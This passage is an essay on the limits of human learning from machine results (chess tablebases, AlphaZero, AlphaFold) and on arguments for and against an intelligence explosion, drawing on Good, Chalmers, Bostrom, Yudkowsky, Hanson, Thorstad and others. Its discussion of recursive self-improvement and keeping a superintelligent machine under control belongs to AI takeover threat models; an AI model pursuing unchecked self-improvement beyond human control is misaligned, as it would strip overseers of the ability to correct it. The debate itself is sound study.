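If any knowledge about games is beyond people's ability to learn, it is probably in the chess endgame tablebases. A tablebase lists every legal position with a given set of pieces, along with the result under perfect play and some measure of how far away the win is. A program builds it backwards. It starts with all the positions in which Black is checkmated, then finds those in which White can give mate at once, then those in which every Black move leads to one of these, and so on until it finds no new ones. The remaining positions are not wins for White. The program does not learn or form anything like a plan.

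Chess tablebases now cover all of the roughly 424 trillion positions with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. The most compact version takes up 18.4 terabytes. A partial table for eight pieces takes up another 63 tebibytes, according to *Op1*, the release announcement from the chess website Lichess. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* describes a seven-piece position that is a forced mate in 549 moves, and a win that takes 584 moves, which the researcher Marc Bourzutschky found among eight-piece endings without pawns. Nobody knows a set of principles that would let a person play such a win.

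Players had trouble with far shorter endings. ChessBase's *Frederic's chess tales* recalls an early table by the computer scientist Ken Thompson for queen against rook, which the queen wins in at most 31 moves. Strong players said this was easy, then failed repeatedly against the computer's perfect defence. The US champion Walter Browne was one of them, but he studied the ending for a few weeks and, in a second attempt, won the rook on the fiftieth move, the last the rules allowed.

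John Roycroft, a British specialist in endgames, took this much further with Donald Michie, one of the founders of AI research in Britain. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) reprints part of Roycroft's account. He had already mastered rook against knight, and made no mistakes when researchers tested him against a complete table. He then chose two bishops against a knight, an ending with one more piece and about 250 million positions. Chess books had treated it as a draw until Thompson computed the table, at Roycroft's suggestion, and showed that the bishops nearly always win. Roycroft began studying the ending in October 1984 with very little access to the table. The researchers measured his play then, and again after he had been free to consult the table as much as he liked.

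Michie and Hayes-Michie report that Roycroft learned a good part of the ending but could not master all of it. He had described the longest win, about 66 moves, as five phases. In one of them the bishops' side must force the enemy king out of a defensive set-up known since 1851, and only four positions do this in a way that stops the set-up from forming again. The next phase lasts more than 20 moves and appears in no textbook, and Roycroft found stretches of it full of "excruciating slowness and mystery".

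The group then turned to queen against two bishops, which they expected to be harder still. Roycroft sent a 71-move win from the table to 13 chess masters and analysts and asked them to describe its main features. Only three replied, all on condition of anonymity. One saw no phases in the play. Another divided it into three, and compared the queen to a dog driving sheep into a pen. The third also found phases, but put the breaks in different places, and wondered whether such phases are real or whether people invent them for teaching. This analyst recognised every manoeuvre he or she could pick out, but had trouble knowing when to use each one, and suspected that "quite possibly there is no such organized pattern" to the choice.

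The same analyst had still learned something useful from the table, which showed that the queen wins unless the bishops reach one particular defensive formation. Earlier players had not known this for certain. The rule fits in a sentence, and anyone who knows it can play for the win where they might once have agreed to a draw.

### When knowledge fits in a person's head

The size of a table is a poor guide to how much a person must learn. With a white king, a white rook and a black king, there are 64³, or 262,144, ways to place the pieces, and about a third of them are illegal with White to move. Three conditions cover all the illegal positions: two pieces share a square, the kings stand next to each other, or Black is in check. Michie and Hayes-Michie describe a program, CIGOL, that was meant to discover such conditions from raw positions. After two examples of kings standing too close together,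 it proposed a new relation between their ranks and asked its user for a name, and the user typed "adjacent". This was only part of one condition, and the user had to reject a false generalisation that CIGOL suggested first, but the program gave people an idea they could use, which a table of answers would not have done.

Computer scientists often measure the complexity of a table by the length of the shortest program that prints it, its Kolmogorov complexity. By this measure even the 549-move win is simple, because the rules of chess and the method of working backwards fit in a program a few pages long. A player can't use that program during a game, because running it takes a large computer a long time. A person needs a rule short enough to remember and quick enough to apply. Aksenov and colleagues measured compression in mathematics by length, but for a player the time it takes to apply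 a rule matters at least as much.

The rule doesn't have to be perfect. A player who takes 90 moves over a 66-move win has still won, if the rules of the game allow it, and Roycroft's partial mastery may be very useful in practice. But the player must avoid any move that throws the win away. Suppose that a rule of thumb avoids such a move 99 per cent of the time, independently on each turn. The player then completes a 10-move win with a probability of 0.99^10, or 90 per cent. Over 66 moves this falls to 52 per cent, and over 549 moves to 0.4 per cent. To have an even chance in the longest win, the player could make only about one fatal error in 800 moves. Many errors only lengthen the win, so the odds in real endings are better than this, but long wins still need much better rules than short ones.

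Rules that good are likely to exist when a task breaks into stages, each with a goal that a player can recognise on reaching it. A player can drive a king to the edge of the board and then think about mate, without looking 30 moves ahead. In the Brinkmann puzzle, a single instruction to take losses early was enough. A task is much harder to summarise when the right move depends on small details whose effects appear only dozens of moves later. If the third analyst was right, queen against two bishops is partly like this, because the manoeuvres are familiar but no rule simpler than the table itself describes their order.

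This limits how well people can match a machine's performance, but it is weak evidence for cognitive closure. People fully understand how a tablebase works and why its verdicts are correct, and they can check any entry against the entries one move further on. If the 549-move win has no summary, the program that computed it contains only a list, not an insight that people are too limited to share. If there is a summary that nobody has found yet, people might find it through more study or with a better version of CIGOL.

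AlphaZero learned from a tiny fraction of all possible positions and plays well in ones it has never seen, so its network must have picked up regularities. A regularity spread over tens of millions of weights may still be too complex for a person to grasp, and nobody can reproduce the program's search in their head. But people might learn the simpler regularities, and researchers have taught some of AlphaZero's concepts to chess grandmasters.

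### AlphaFold and knowledge that stays in the machine

DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's folded shape from its sequence of amino acids. Go professionals changed how they think about the game after AlphaGo, but biologists have not acquired a comparable feel for how a sequence will fold. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore class AlphaFold as an "unlearnable and unpreservable machine discovery".

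The evidence is too weak to call AlphaFold's discoveries "unlearnable." They also write that these discoveries have not yet become human intuitions, which is all that anyone has observed. Biologists have little reason to try to learn them. Go players must compete without the program, as did everyone in the Brinkmann experiment, so they could benefit only by learning. A biologist can simply run AlphaFold again. People may well leave a skill in the machine because that takes less effort, and this is hard to tell apart from being unable to learn it.

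Biologists have nevertheless caught up with AlphaFold in one of the three senses. They can check a predicted shape by experiment, for instance with X-rays, and they use the predictions to work out what a protein does or where a drug might attach to it. A trained person can study and understand each predicted shape. But biologists cannot make the predictions themselves, or explain in general terms how the program gets from sequence to shape.

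This arrangement makes people dependent on the program. In nine of the 15 mixed populations, people still had the machines' strategy long after the machines had left. By contrast, if every copy of AlphaFold disappeared, biologists would keep the shapes they had already recorded but lose this way of predicting new ones. That loss is unlikely, because copies are easy to keep. The dependence matters more when the program is wrong, because people who can't judge the answer themselves must rely on an experiment to find the mistake. Brinkmann and colleagues also suggest that AI systems trained on one another's outputs may pass on strategies that are opaque to people, so that human and machine cultures diverge. That could happen even if people were capable of learning every one of those strategies, because nobody needed to.

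## The case for an intelligence explosion

People designed AlphaZero and AlphaFold, and neither program can design a better version of itself. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, considered what would happen if a machine could. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that does every kind of intellectual work far better than the cleverest person. Designing machines is intellectual work, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could then design even better ones, and human intelligence "would be left far behind".

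The first step of this argument is fairly safe. If people built the machine and it is a better designer than they are, it should be able to improve on their work, including itself. The later steps also require each new machine to be enough of a better designer to improve on itself in turn. Good's definition doesn't guarantee this, although he called the explosion unquestionable. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writers often cut that condition from the quotation.

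The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea its best-known name, the singularity. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction traces this sense of the word to a short piece he wrote for the magazine *Omni* in 1983. He wrote there that history after the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence would be as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He thought that a novelist setting a story more than a century ahead therefore needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

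Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030. He expected progress to speed up afterwards, much as it did when humans appeared. Animals mostly adapt at the pace of natural selection, whereas people can test a plan mentally and drop it if it would fail. Machines that ran such tests much faster would bring a similar jump in the speed of progress, and they could use their speed to create still more intelligent machines.

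Vinge did not think speed alone would produce what he called "strong superhumanity." He described a human-like mind that merely runs faster as weakly superhuman. He doubted that a dog whose mind was sped up until it had lived through a thousand years would come to understand anything the way a person does. This is a reason not to infer an intelligence explosion merely from how fast AlphaGo Zero played through its games. But weak superhumanity could still matter a great deal, because an AI researcher who worked a thousand times faster than usual would finish a forty-year career in about two weeks.

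### Chalmers's argument

David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher of mind, turned Good's paragraph into an argument whose premises an opponent can deny one at a time. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument is then:

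1. AI will exist before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon" to mean within decades, so his claim about dates is weaker than Vinge's. He also qualifies each line of the argument with "absent defeaters".

For the first premise, he argues that the brain is a machine that people should eventually be able to emulate. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

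The second premise requires people to first build AI by what Chalmers calls an extendible method, which is one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction is not extendible, because getting better at conceiving children doesn't make the children more intelligent. Copying a brain in software isn't extendible either, since a more exact copy is no more intelligent than the original. Chalmers finds machine learning more promising, because engineers could improve the learning algorithm or extend the training.

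### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers supports the third premise by setting out Good's reasoning as a chain of systems, each of which creates the next. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, let AI₀ be its creator, and let δ be the ratio of AI₁'s intelligence to AI₀'s. If every system in the chain can create another that is at least δ times as intelligent, intelligence eventually passes any given level. If each system is 10 per cent more intelligent than its creator (δ = 1.1), intelligence passes 100 times its starting level after 49 generations.

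An intelligence explosion requires that a gain in intelligence bring at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument. Suppose instead that a 10 per cent gain in intelligence allows only a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine still designs a better one, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent above the starting level, so even an endless chain of improvements is not enough for an explosion.

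Chalmers needs the thesis to hold for only one type of system, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence. But his evidence for it is thin. He observes that the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person is relatively small, yet it made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Turing, however, built on the work of other mathematicians and engineers. The example is also about how much a person invents, which is little evidence of whether a designer who is 10 per cent more intelligent can build a machine that is 10 per cent more intelligent. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* later published 26 responses to the paper, and Chalmers wrote in *The Singularity: A Reply* that he was mildly disappointed that none of them concentrated on this thesis.

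Whether intelligence "explodes" also depends partly on the scale used to measure it, since the same steady growth of 10 per cent becomes a series of equal additions on a logarithmic scale. Chalmers replies that the argument should use a scale that fits our ordinary sense of what counts as far more intelligent. He also shows how to make the argument without treating intelligence as a single quantity. The argument then requires one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, where better programmers can create still better ones. Other abilities, such as scientific reasoning, must rise along with it. Otherwise, there may be an explosion in programming ability without much improvement in science.

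### What could stop the chain

Chalmers uses "defeater" for anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Examples include nuclear war, a shortage of energy or money, governments forbidding the research, and AI+ systems deciding that building a successor is not in their interests. The definition is deliberately narrow, because the conclusion would be nearly empty if defeaters included everything that could prevent superintelligence. Diminishing returns are not a defeater, because they would mean that the systems lacked the ability.

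He thinks the most likely defeater is a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the US Military Academy at West Point, they agreed that their government would probably not try to stop AI+, since a foreign power might then build it first. Their reasoning makes it less likely that one country would prevent AI+ on its own, but it doesn't rule out an agreement between countries.

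### How much each improvement helps the next

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, put the proportionality question in economic terms. An AI system can use its mental work to improve its own programs or hardware, and the improved system can do more work of the same kind. Yudkowsky calls this gain the return on cognitive reinvestment, and asks whether it is large enough for the process to sustain itself.

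To introduce the problem, he describes the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron in the pile led to an average of k new neutrons. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Fermi's pile had a k of only 1.0006, and its activity doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut it down after 28 minutes, enough time for a 16,000-fold increase. It grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons came out after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 without the delayed neutrons, the activity would have doubled every tenth of a second.

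The uranium comparison separates the size of the return, k, from the time needed to get it, though Yudkowsky does not offer it as evidence that intelligence behaves like uranium. If k is well below 1, he expects an intelligence "fizzle", in which huge amounts of extra computing produce very little improvement. If k is slightly above 1, he expects AI to speed up the whole economy gradually, as past inventions did. An explosion, in his account, needs a k well above 1 and a short generation time, which is the time one cycle of improvement takes. A system that improves its own code can benefit quickly, while one that needs a new chip factory must wait years.

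Yudkowsky's evidence for large returns comes mainly from human evolution. The fossil record does not suggest that each successive improvement in our ancestors' brains took ten times as long as the last. He also draws evidence from the brain's energy use, which is about a fifth of the body's total. Whenever a mutation made the brain more efficient, natural selection could have kept the same abilities in a smaller brain that used less energy, but over the long run brains grew. Yudkowsky infers that improvements in brain design raised the return on additional brain tissue.

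This is some evidence against the fizzle, at least up to the human level, but much weaker evidence for a k well above 1. It comes from a single lineage, and Yudkowsky warns that different things may be difficult for evolution and for engineers. Those brains were also improved by natural selection, not by our ancestors using their growing intelligence to redesign their own neurons, so we cannot tell from the record how well that would have gone.

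The philosopher Nick Bostrom condensed the matter into a ratio in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort going into a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much effort a given improvement requires. Suppose that 1,000 researchers are improving a system, and that AI then adds as much design effort as 9,000 more. Progress becomes ten times as fast if the next gains are no harder than the last, but falls to half its old rate if they are 20 times as hard.

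Bostrom emphasises the "crossover", the point after which the system's own work contributes most of the optimisation power. From then on, each gain in ability also increases the effort behind the next one. He argues that recalcitrance might be low at that stage, because a better program may be able to run at once on many existing computers, and a system that has just learned to read well can take in whole libraries. He concludes that a transition lasting decades is unlikely.

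The ratio helps show where people disagree, but it cannot be used to predict anything until someone can say how recalcitrance changes. Those who expect an explosion must assume that recalcitrance rises more slowly than optimisation power, which is close to the proportionality thesis. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes this part of the case, arguing that Chalmers and Bostrom rely on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth.

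### Why self-play is not enough

AlphaGo Zero's training also contains a loop, in which the network and the search improve each other. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls improvement recursive if the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. AlphaGo Zero comes close to this, because for a while its gains at Go helped it improve further.

However, the program's stronger play improved its later learning only by producing better training games. People had fixed the learning algorithm, the network design and the goal, so after millions of games the network still learned by the same method as on the first day. The rating curve that Silver and colleagues published climbs steeply for about a day and much more slowly over the next two. People then chose a deeper network and a longer training run, which produced a much stronger program.

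DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for chess, starting from random weights, so nothing the Go network had learned carried over. If studying Go had made AlphaZero a better learner, it should have been able to bring that advantage to its next game.

AlphaGo Zero's training was therefore a knowledge explosion but not, by itself, an intelligence explosion. In Chalmers's terms, skill at Go is not a self-amplifying ability, because a program that plays better Go is no better at building Go programs. Narrowness alone would not rule a program out, since Chalmers allows that an intelligence explosion could in principle begin with a system far below human intelligence, as long as it could design a better successor. A program that could only invent better learning algorithms would be a more worrying candidate than one that could beat every living Go player.

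In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh draws much the same distinction for AI in general, between the intelligence needed to do a task and the ability to improve that intelligence. He writes that neural networks had become much better at recognising speech without their learning algorithms improving themselves, and that any progress on the algorithms was the hard work of people. That was a fair description of AI at the time, but it doesn't show that AI systems cannot take over this work, as the argument for an explosion predicts they will.

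Self-play gives the argument limited support. Once people had found a good design, a program using it took only three days to learn more about Go than any person knows. If machines began producing new designs, and each one could learn this quickly, training would add little to the time between generations. An intelligence explosion might then be a series of knowledge explosions, each with a better learner than the last.

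### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

By the time AlphaGo Zero appeared, Yudkowsky had been arguing about runaway AI for years with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their main exchange, which took place on a blog in late 2008. "Foom" is their word for the sudden takeoff of a single system. Hanson agreed that AI could make the world economy grow much faster, but he doubted that one small project could advance faster than the rest of the world. He thought broad competence came from many tools and pieces of knowledge, which firms develop separately and share.

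Yudkowsky thought that AlphaGo Zero counted against this. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, he pointed out that DeepMind had thrown away centuries of human Go knowledge and ended up with a stronger program and a simpler design. He also noted that a single laboratory had gone from first seriously challenging a professional to playing far beyond any human in about two years. This happened without any self-improvement, so he concluded that very rapid gains did not depend on it.

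He expected sceptics to reply that Go is a closed system. He thought they could now keep their position only by assuming that the real world contains many facts that even a very fast AI system could not learn quickly, although people manage to learn them from one another. He proposed writing this assumption down and watching for evidence against it. He also granted that AlphaGo was plainly not a general intelligence.

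Hanson answered that computer scientists had been finding simple, general tools for decades. Sorting algorithms put lists in order at superhuman speed, and linear regression finds patterns in data that no person could find by eye. Each works across many fields, but all of them together had not come close to general intelligence. In his experience, most useful software combines simple tools in complicated ways, and managing that complexity is the hard part. AlphaGo Zero added another tool, and he saw no reason to think it was the last one needed. A year earlier, after the first AlphaGo match, he had asked for a data set of software projects that would show whether some kinds of AI advance in unusually large and general leaps.

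Yudkowsky could fairly claim that accumulated human knowledge had not kept people ahead of machines in Go, where many would have expected it to matter, and that a fairly simple design had been enough to overtake them. This may not extend to medicine or law, where a program has no exact rules from which to generate its own experience, as AlphaGo Zero had. The design also looks less simple when one counts the long history of human research behind its network and tree search, and the essay acknowledges that DeepMind had specialised chips and expertise that others lacked.

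Hanson could fairly claim that one program for one game is weak evidence about the range of abilities that an economy needs. But if he counts every new method as just one more tool, no single method could count as evidence for Yudkowsky until it was too late for the evidence to be useful. Tools differ in how much they can do, and the method behind AlphaZero mastered three games that had each needed its own specialised programs. Hanson accepted that neither view could easily be proved wrong.

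Language models have since provided a better test, with mixed results. They write computer programs, prove theorems and answer questions in most fields, and their designs are simple compared with the patchwork of tools Hanson had in mind, so Yudkowsky was closer on that point. But developers trained these models on an enormous amount of human writing, so they started from accumulated human knowledge, which AlphaGo Zero did not use. Yudkowsky has since said that events went even further in his direction than he had argued. He has also said he was surprised that AI became much more capable without improving itself, and that it may therefore stay for some time at an interesting level short of superintelligence before any foom.

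### The case from automated AI research

Recent defenders rely more on what AI systems now do inside the companies that build them than on games or evolution. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as AI-driven progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Thore Graepel, who helped create AlphaGo.

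Chan and colleagues argue that as AI systems get better at AI research, they add to the effective number of researchers. This larger workforce then produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. They concentrate on software because a company can use an improved program in the next round of research almost immediately, whereas better chips take years to design and manufacture.

AI systems were writing over 80 per cent of Anthropic's approved code by May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. By August 2026 they were completing 26 per cent of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision, compared with about 1 per cent earlier in the year. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems matched expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading company's computers could run the equivalent of millions of top human researchers, whereas such companies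 now employ thousands.

These figures show that AI systems are taking over the work, but not yet that the work is speeding itself up. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says explicitly that more AI participation does not demonstrate a sustained process of improvement. A company whose machines write all the code may still have to wait just as long for its experiments to finish. Chan and colleagues also argue that progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or slower. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that ten times more researchers would speed things up to the same extent. A restaurant with ten cooks would serve far fewer meals if it lost nine of them, but hiring ninety more would not increase its output tenfold if it still had the same number of stoves.

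Chan and colleagues accept that such frictions exist. Good ideas may become harder to find, and training data and computing power for experiments may run short. Some tasks may be hard to automate, and large training runs can take three months or more however clever the researchers are. They describe the evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed, and conclude only that an explosion is possible.

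Unlike Good's, this version of the argument doesn't require a machine that surpasses people at everything. Systems that are good at AI research and easy to copy might be enough to start the loop. But a larger workforce is not the same as a more intelligent one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out that many recent models describe AI systems that come to need less computing power, so that the same computers can run more of them. He calls this an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion. It resembles Vinge's weak superhumanity, but with many minds instead of one fast one. Ord treats it as a lower bound, because the AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

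Even a temporary acceleration could produce the kind of lead that Hanson thought unlikely. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that openly available models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. A follower can close such a gap at the present pace of progress. But if the leader's research suddenly ran ten times as fast, it would make more progress in four months than it would have made in three years at the old rate.

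Automated AI research has some of the features that made Go suitable for self-play. An AI system can change a training program, run it and measure whether the result improved, and Chan and colleagues expect this quick feedback to help. The feedback is less dependable than the result of a Go game, because a change that helps a small model may not help a large one, and testing it at full scale takes a lot of time and computing power. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that partial loops of this sort are arguably already running, and suggests that they could fizzle out if methods for evaluating new systems don't improve fast enough. AlphaGo Zero didn't have this problem, because the rules of Go determine who won a game no matter how strong the players are.

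## The case against an intelligence explosion

Many critics of the intelligence explosion accept that machines will become more intelligent than people. In 2017 Walsh expected this to happen within 30 or 40 years, and Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may come close to human intelligence. They doubt that runaway self-improvement would follow. Some of their objections, if correct, mean that self-improvement never speeds up. Others mean only that its speed or extent is limited, which could still leave machines much more intelligent than people.

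### How much growth an explosion needs

Thorstad argues against the claim that the intelligence of self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He considers this improbable from the outset, so he thinks its defenders need unusually strong evidence. Even exponential growth may be too slow to support the claim, since at 2 per cent a year intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Many defenders therefore assume hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. The Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten, in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, knows of no theoretical basis for expecting hyperbolic growth, and observes that virtually nothing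 in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially.

Growth that accelerates often stops accelerating. Thorstad's example is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known 1960 model extrapolated population growth to infinity by 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

This is a good reason to distrust extrapolation, but it counts mainly against the most extreme version of the hypothesis. Chan and colleagues require only years of progress in months or less, and research that ran ten times as fast for two or three years would meet that standard. Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge.

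### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad argues that research gets harder as the easy discoveries are used up, much as fishing gets harder in a pond that nobody restocks. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount produced fewer than one. Computer chips are a closer parallel to AI. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law, but keeping this up took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because the remaining discoveries would be harder for any researcher to make.

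He is probably right about that. But in Good's loop better machines add to the research effort, whereas better chips did not automatically produce more chip researchers. There were between 21 and 22 doublings from 1971 to 2014, so each took about 14 per cent more effort than the one before. If every doubling had also doubled the number of researchers, and nothing else had slowed the work, each doubling would have taken 57 per cent as long as the last. If the first had taken two years, infinitely many doublings would have taken less than five years in total.

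Real chips could never improve like this, because someone has to build the factories. But the calculation shows that ideas can get steadily harder to find without preventing an explosion. The objection succeeds only if the difficulty grows faster than the effort that each improvement adds. Economists have tried to estimate this for AI software.

### Bottlenecks

The factories are an example of what Thorstad calls a bottleneck. If nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the last tenth can't, the whole process can never go more than ten times as fast. When the nine-tenths run s times as fast, the overall speed-up is

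1 / (0.1 + 0.9/s)

This is 5.3 for s = 10 and 9.9 for s = 1,000. Better hardware requires mines, power stations and chip plants costing billions of dollars, and Thorstad finds it implausible that all of these could suddenly become thousands of times more efficient. He concludes that a single bottleneck could halt an intelligence explosion. In this example, the bottleneck would stop research from accelerating further, but research would continue at nearly ten times its old speed. This limits how fast an explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense could be, but gives little reason to think one won't happen.

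François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, argued in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* that self-improving systems cannot grow exponentially in practice, because other parts of the system always become bottlenecks. Yudkowsky answered him point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He wrote that the world economy has grown exponentially because people work around shortages. He also guessed that if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times as fast while their computers stayed the same, progress might be 50 times as fast.

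Economic growth refutes Chollet's general statement. But the world economy has grown by only a few per cent a year, so it also shows how slow exponential growth can be when many things have to improve together. The figure of 50 is a guess that depends heavily on how long researchers would have to wait for their experiments.

### What chess ratings show about computing power

A further objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources that go into it. Felten argued for this on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, using a graph of chess ratings. From the 1980s to 2017, the rating of the best programs rose in nearly a straight line, by about 50 Elo points a year, while computing power grew by about 60 per cent a year and algorithms improved at a similar pace.

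A player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score 64 per cent. Over ten years, the best program gained about 500 rating points, so it could expect to score about 95 per cent against its predecessor, while computing power grew a hundredfold. The next 500 points came with another hundredfold increase. So steady gains did come with exponentially growing inputs, although the graph doesn't show how much of the improvement came from faster computers and how much from better algorithms.

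Felten then asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess, so that the rate of improvement grew only with the logarithm of the designer's intelligence. The table compares this rule with others. Every case starts at the same rate, which would double the starting level in one year if it stayed constant.

| The rate of improvement | Time to reach 1,000 times the starting level |
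|---|---|
| stays constant | 999 years |
| grows with the logarithm of intelligence | about 149 years |
| grows in proportion to intelligence | 6.9 years |
| grows with the square of intelligence | just under 1 year |

If machine design follows the logarithmic rule, there is no intelligence explosion. Felten finds such diminishing returns very plausible but says nobody can know for sure.

Some readers objected that Elo is the wrong scale. In CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten conceded that anyone can convert Elo into an exponential scale that makes the same predictions, using ratios of ratings instead of differences. He prefers Elo because chess officials adopted it long before this debate. That reason is weak, since a convenient way of ranking human players need not measure anything relevant to building AI. Still, switching to the exponential scale only partly helps the case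 for an intelligence explosion, because it took a hundredfold increase in computing power to gain 500 Elo points, which is an 18-fold gain on that scale.

Felten added that chess programs would soon stop improving on either scale. Perfect play probably corresponds to a rating of about 3600, and AlphaZero may already have been around 3500. Designing AI may have a ceiling too, but nobody has estimated where it is.

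Thorstad cites a 2022 survey by Thompson and colleagues, which found that computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. These results are the best evidence against proportional returns. They are weaker evidence about practical consequences, because steady progress can eventually make a program useful, as it did with AlphaFold.

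### Thorstad on Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad replies to Chalmers that the comparison between Turing and an average person is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It can't show that returns stay high through many rounds of self-improvement. He also doubts that the comparison is about intelligence, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but far worse at designing computers.

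Bostrom gave more detailed reasons to expect low recalcitrance, meaning that improvements would take little effort. Thorstad accepts that engineers could simplify an emulated brain, give a system more to read or run it on more computers, but he sees no reason to think the gains would be large or sustained enough for an intelligence explosion. He notes that humanity already has the Library of Congress and has made only limited progress with it. This reply is less convincing, because no person has read more than a small fraction of the library. Bostrom also suggested that one clever software insight, or a shift towards general reasoning, might produce a sudden leap, but Thorstad says this merely restates the hope that one will occur.

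The most interesting disagreement concerns Moore's law. Bostrom's ratio is dI/dt = O/R, where I is intelligence, O is optimisation power and R is recalcitrance. Bostrom supposes that, before AI systems contribute much to their own design, a constant effort doubles their capacity every 18 months. Regular doubling means that dI/dt is proportional to I, so with O constant, R must be proportional to 1/I. Once the systems do the work themselves, O also grows in proportion to I, so dI/dt becomes proportional to I², which is the hyperbolic growth in the last row of the table.

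Thorstad answers that effort rose 18-fold rather than staying constant, and that intelligence did not double along with the hardware. His point about effort matters less than he suggests. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014. If intelligence had risen with them, accounting for the 18-fold rise in effort would lower Bostrom's I² only to about I^1.8, which still gives hyperbolic growth.

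The point about intelligence is much more damaging to Bostrom's argument. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. If each doubling of hardware instead adds a fixed amount to intelligence, as it does to chess ratings, R rises and the explosion disappears. The case against Bostrom therefore depends on how we measure intelligence, as Felten's argument does.

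### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Chollet argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence, in which case there may be nothing to measure. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no method beats random guessing when averaged over every possible problem. In his view, human intelligence is specialized for being human, just as an octopus's is specialized for being an octopus.

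Yudkowsky's reply uses coin tosses. A program that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance does well with only one sort of coin. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of heads after M heads and N tails as

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives a 67 per cent chance of heads on the next toss, and with enough tosses it can learn the bias of any coin. A person can also detect that a coin is alternating between heads and tails, which Laplace's rule cannot do. Each predictor copes with a wider range of situations than the one before. The no-free-lunch theorem gives equal weight to worlds in which the past is no guide to the future, but in our world the past is a guide.

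This shows that one system can be more general than another, but it doesn't supply a unit, so nobody can say how many times more general a person is than Laplace's rule. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, adds that standard tests miss much of what matters, such as choosing worthwhile goals and judging when to abandon them. Predictions that AI will be "a thousand times more intelligent" may therefore mean very little. But an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on those predictions, because one self-amplifying ability would be enough to start one, as Chalmers observed, and skill at AI research is easier to define than intelligence.

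### Culture and new concepts

Chollet mainly argued that intelligence depends on its surroundings. He wrote that a clever person raised in the jungle is "but a hairless ape", and that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world. He thought civilisation, with its books, tools and billions of brains, would eventually build superhuman AI, but that no single AI could then do the same alone. Civilisation has long been improving itself, yet he saw only linear progress in science.

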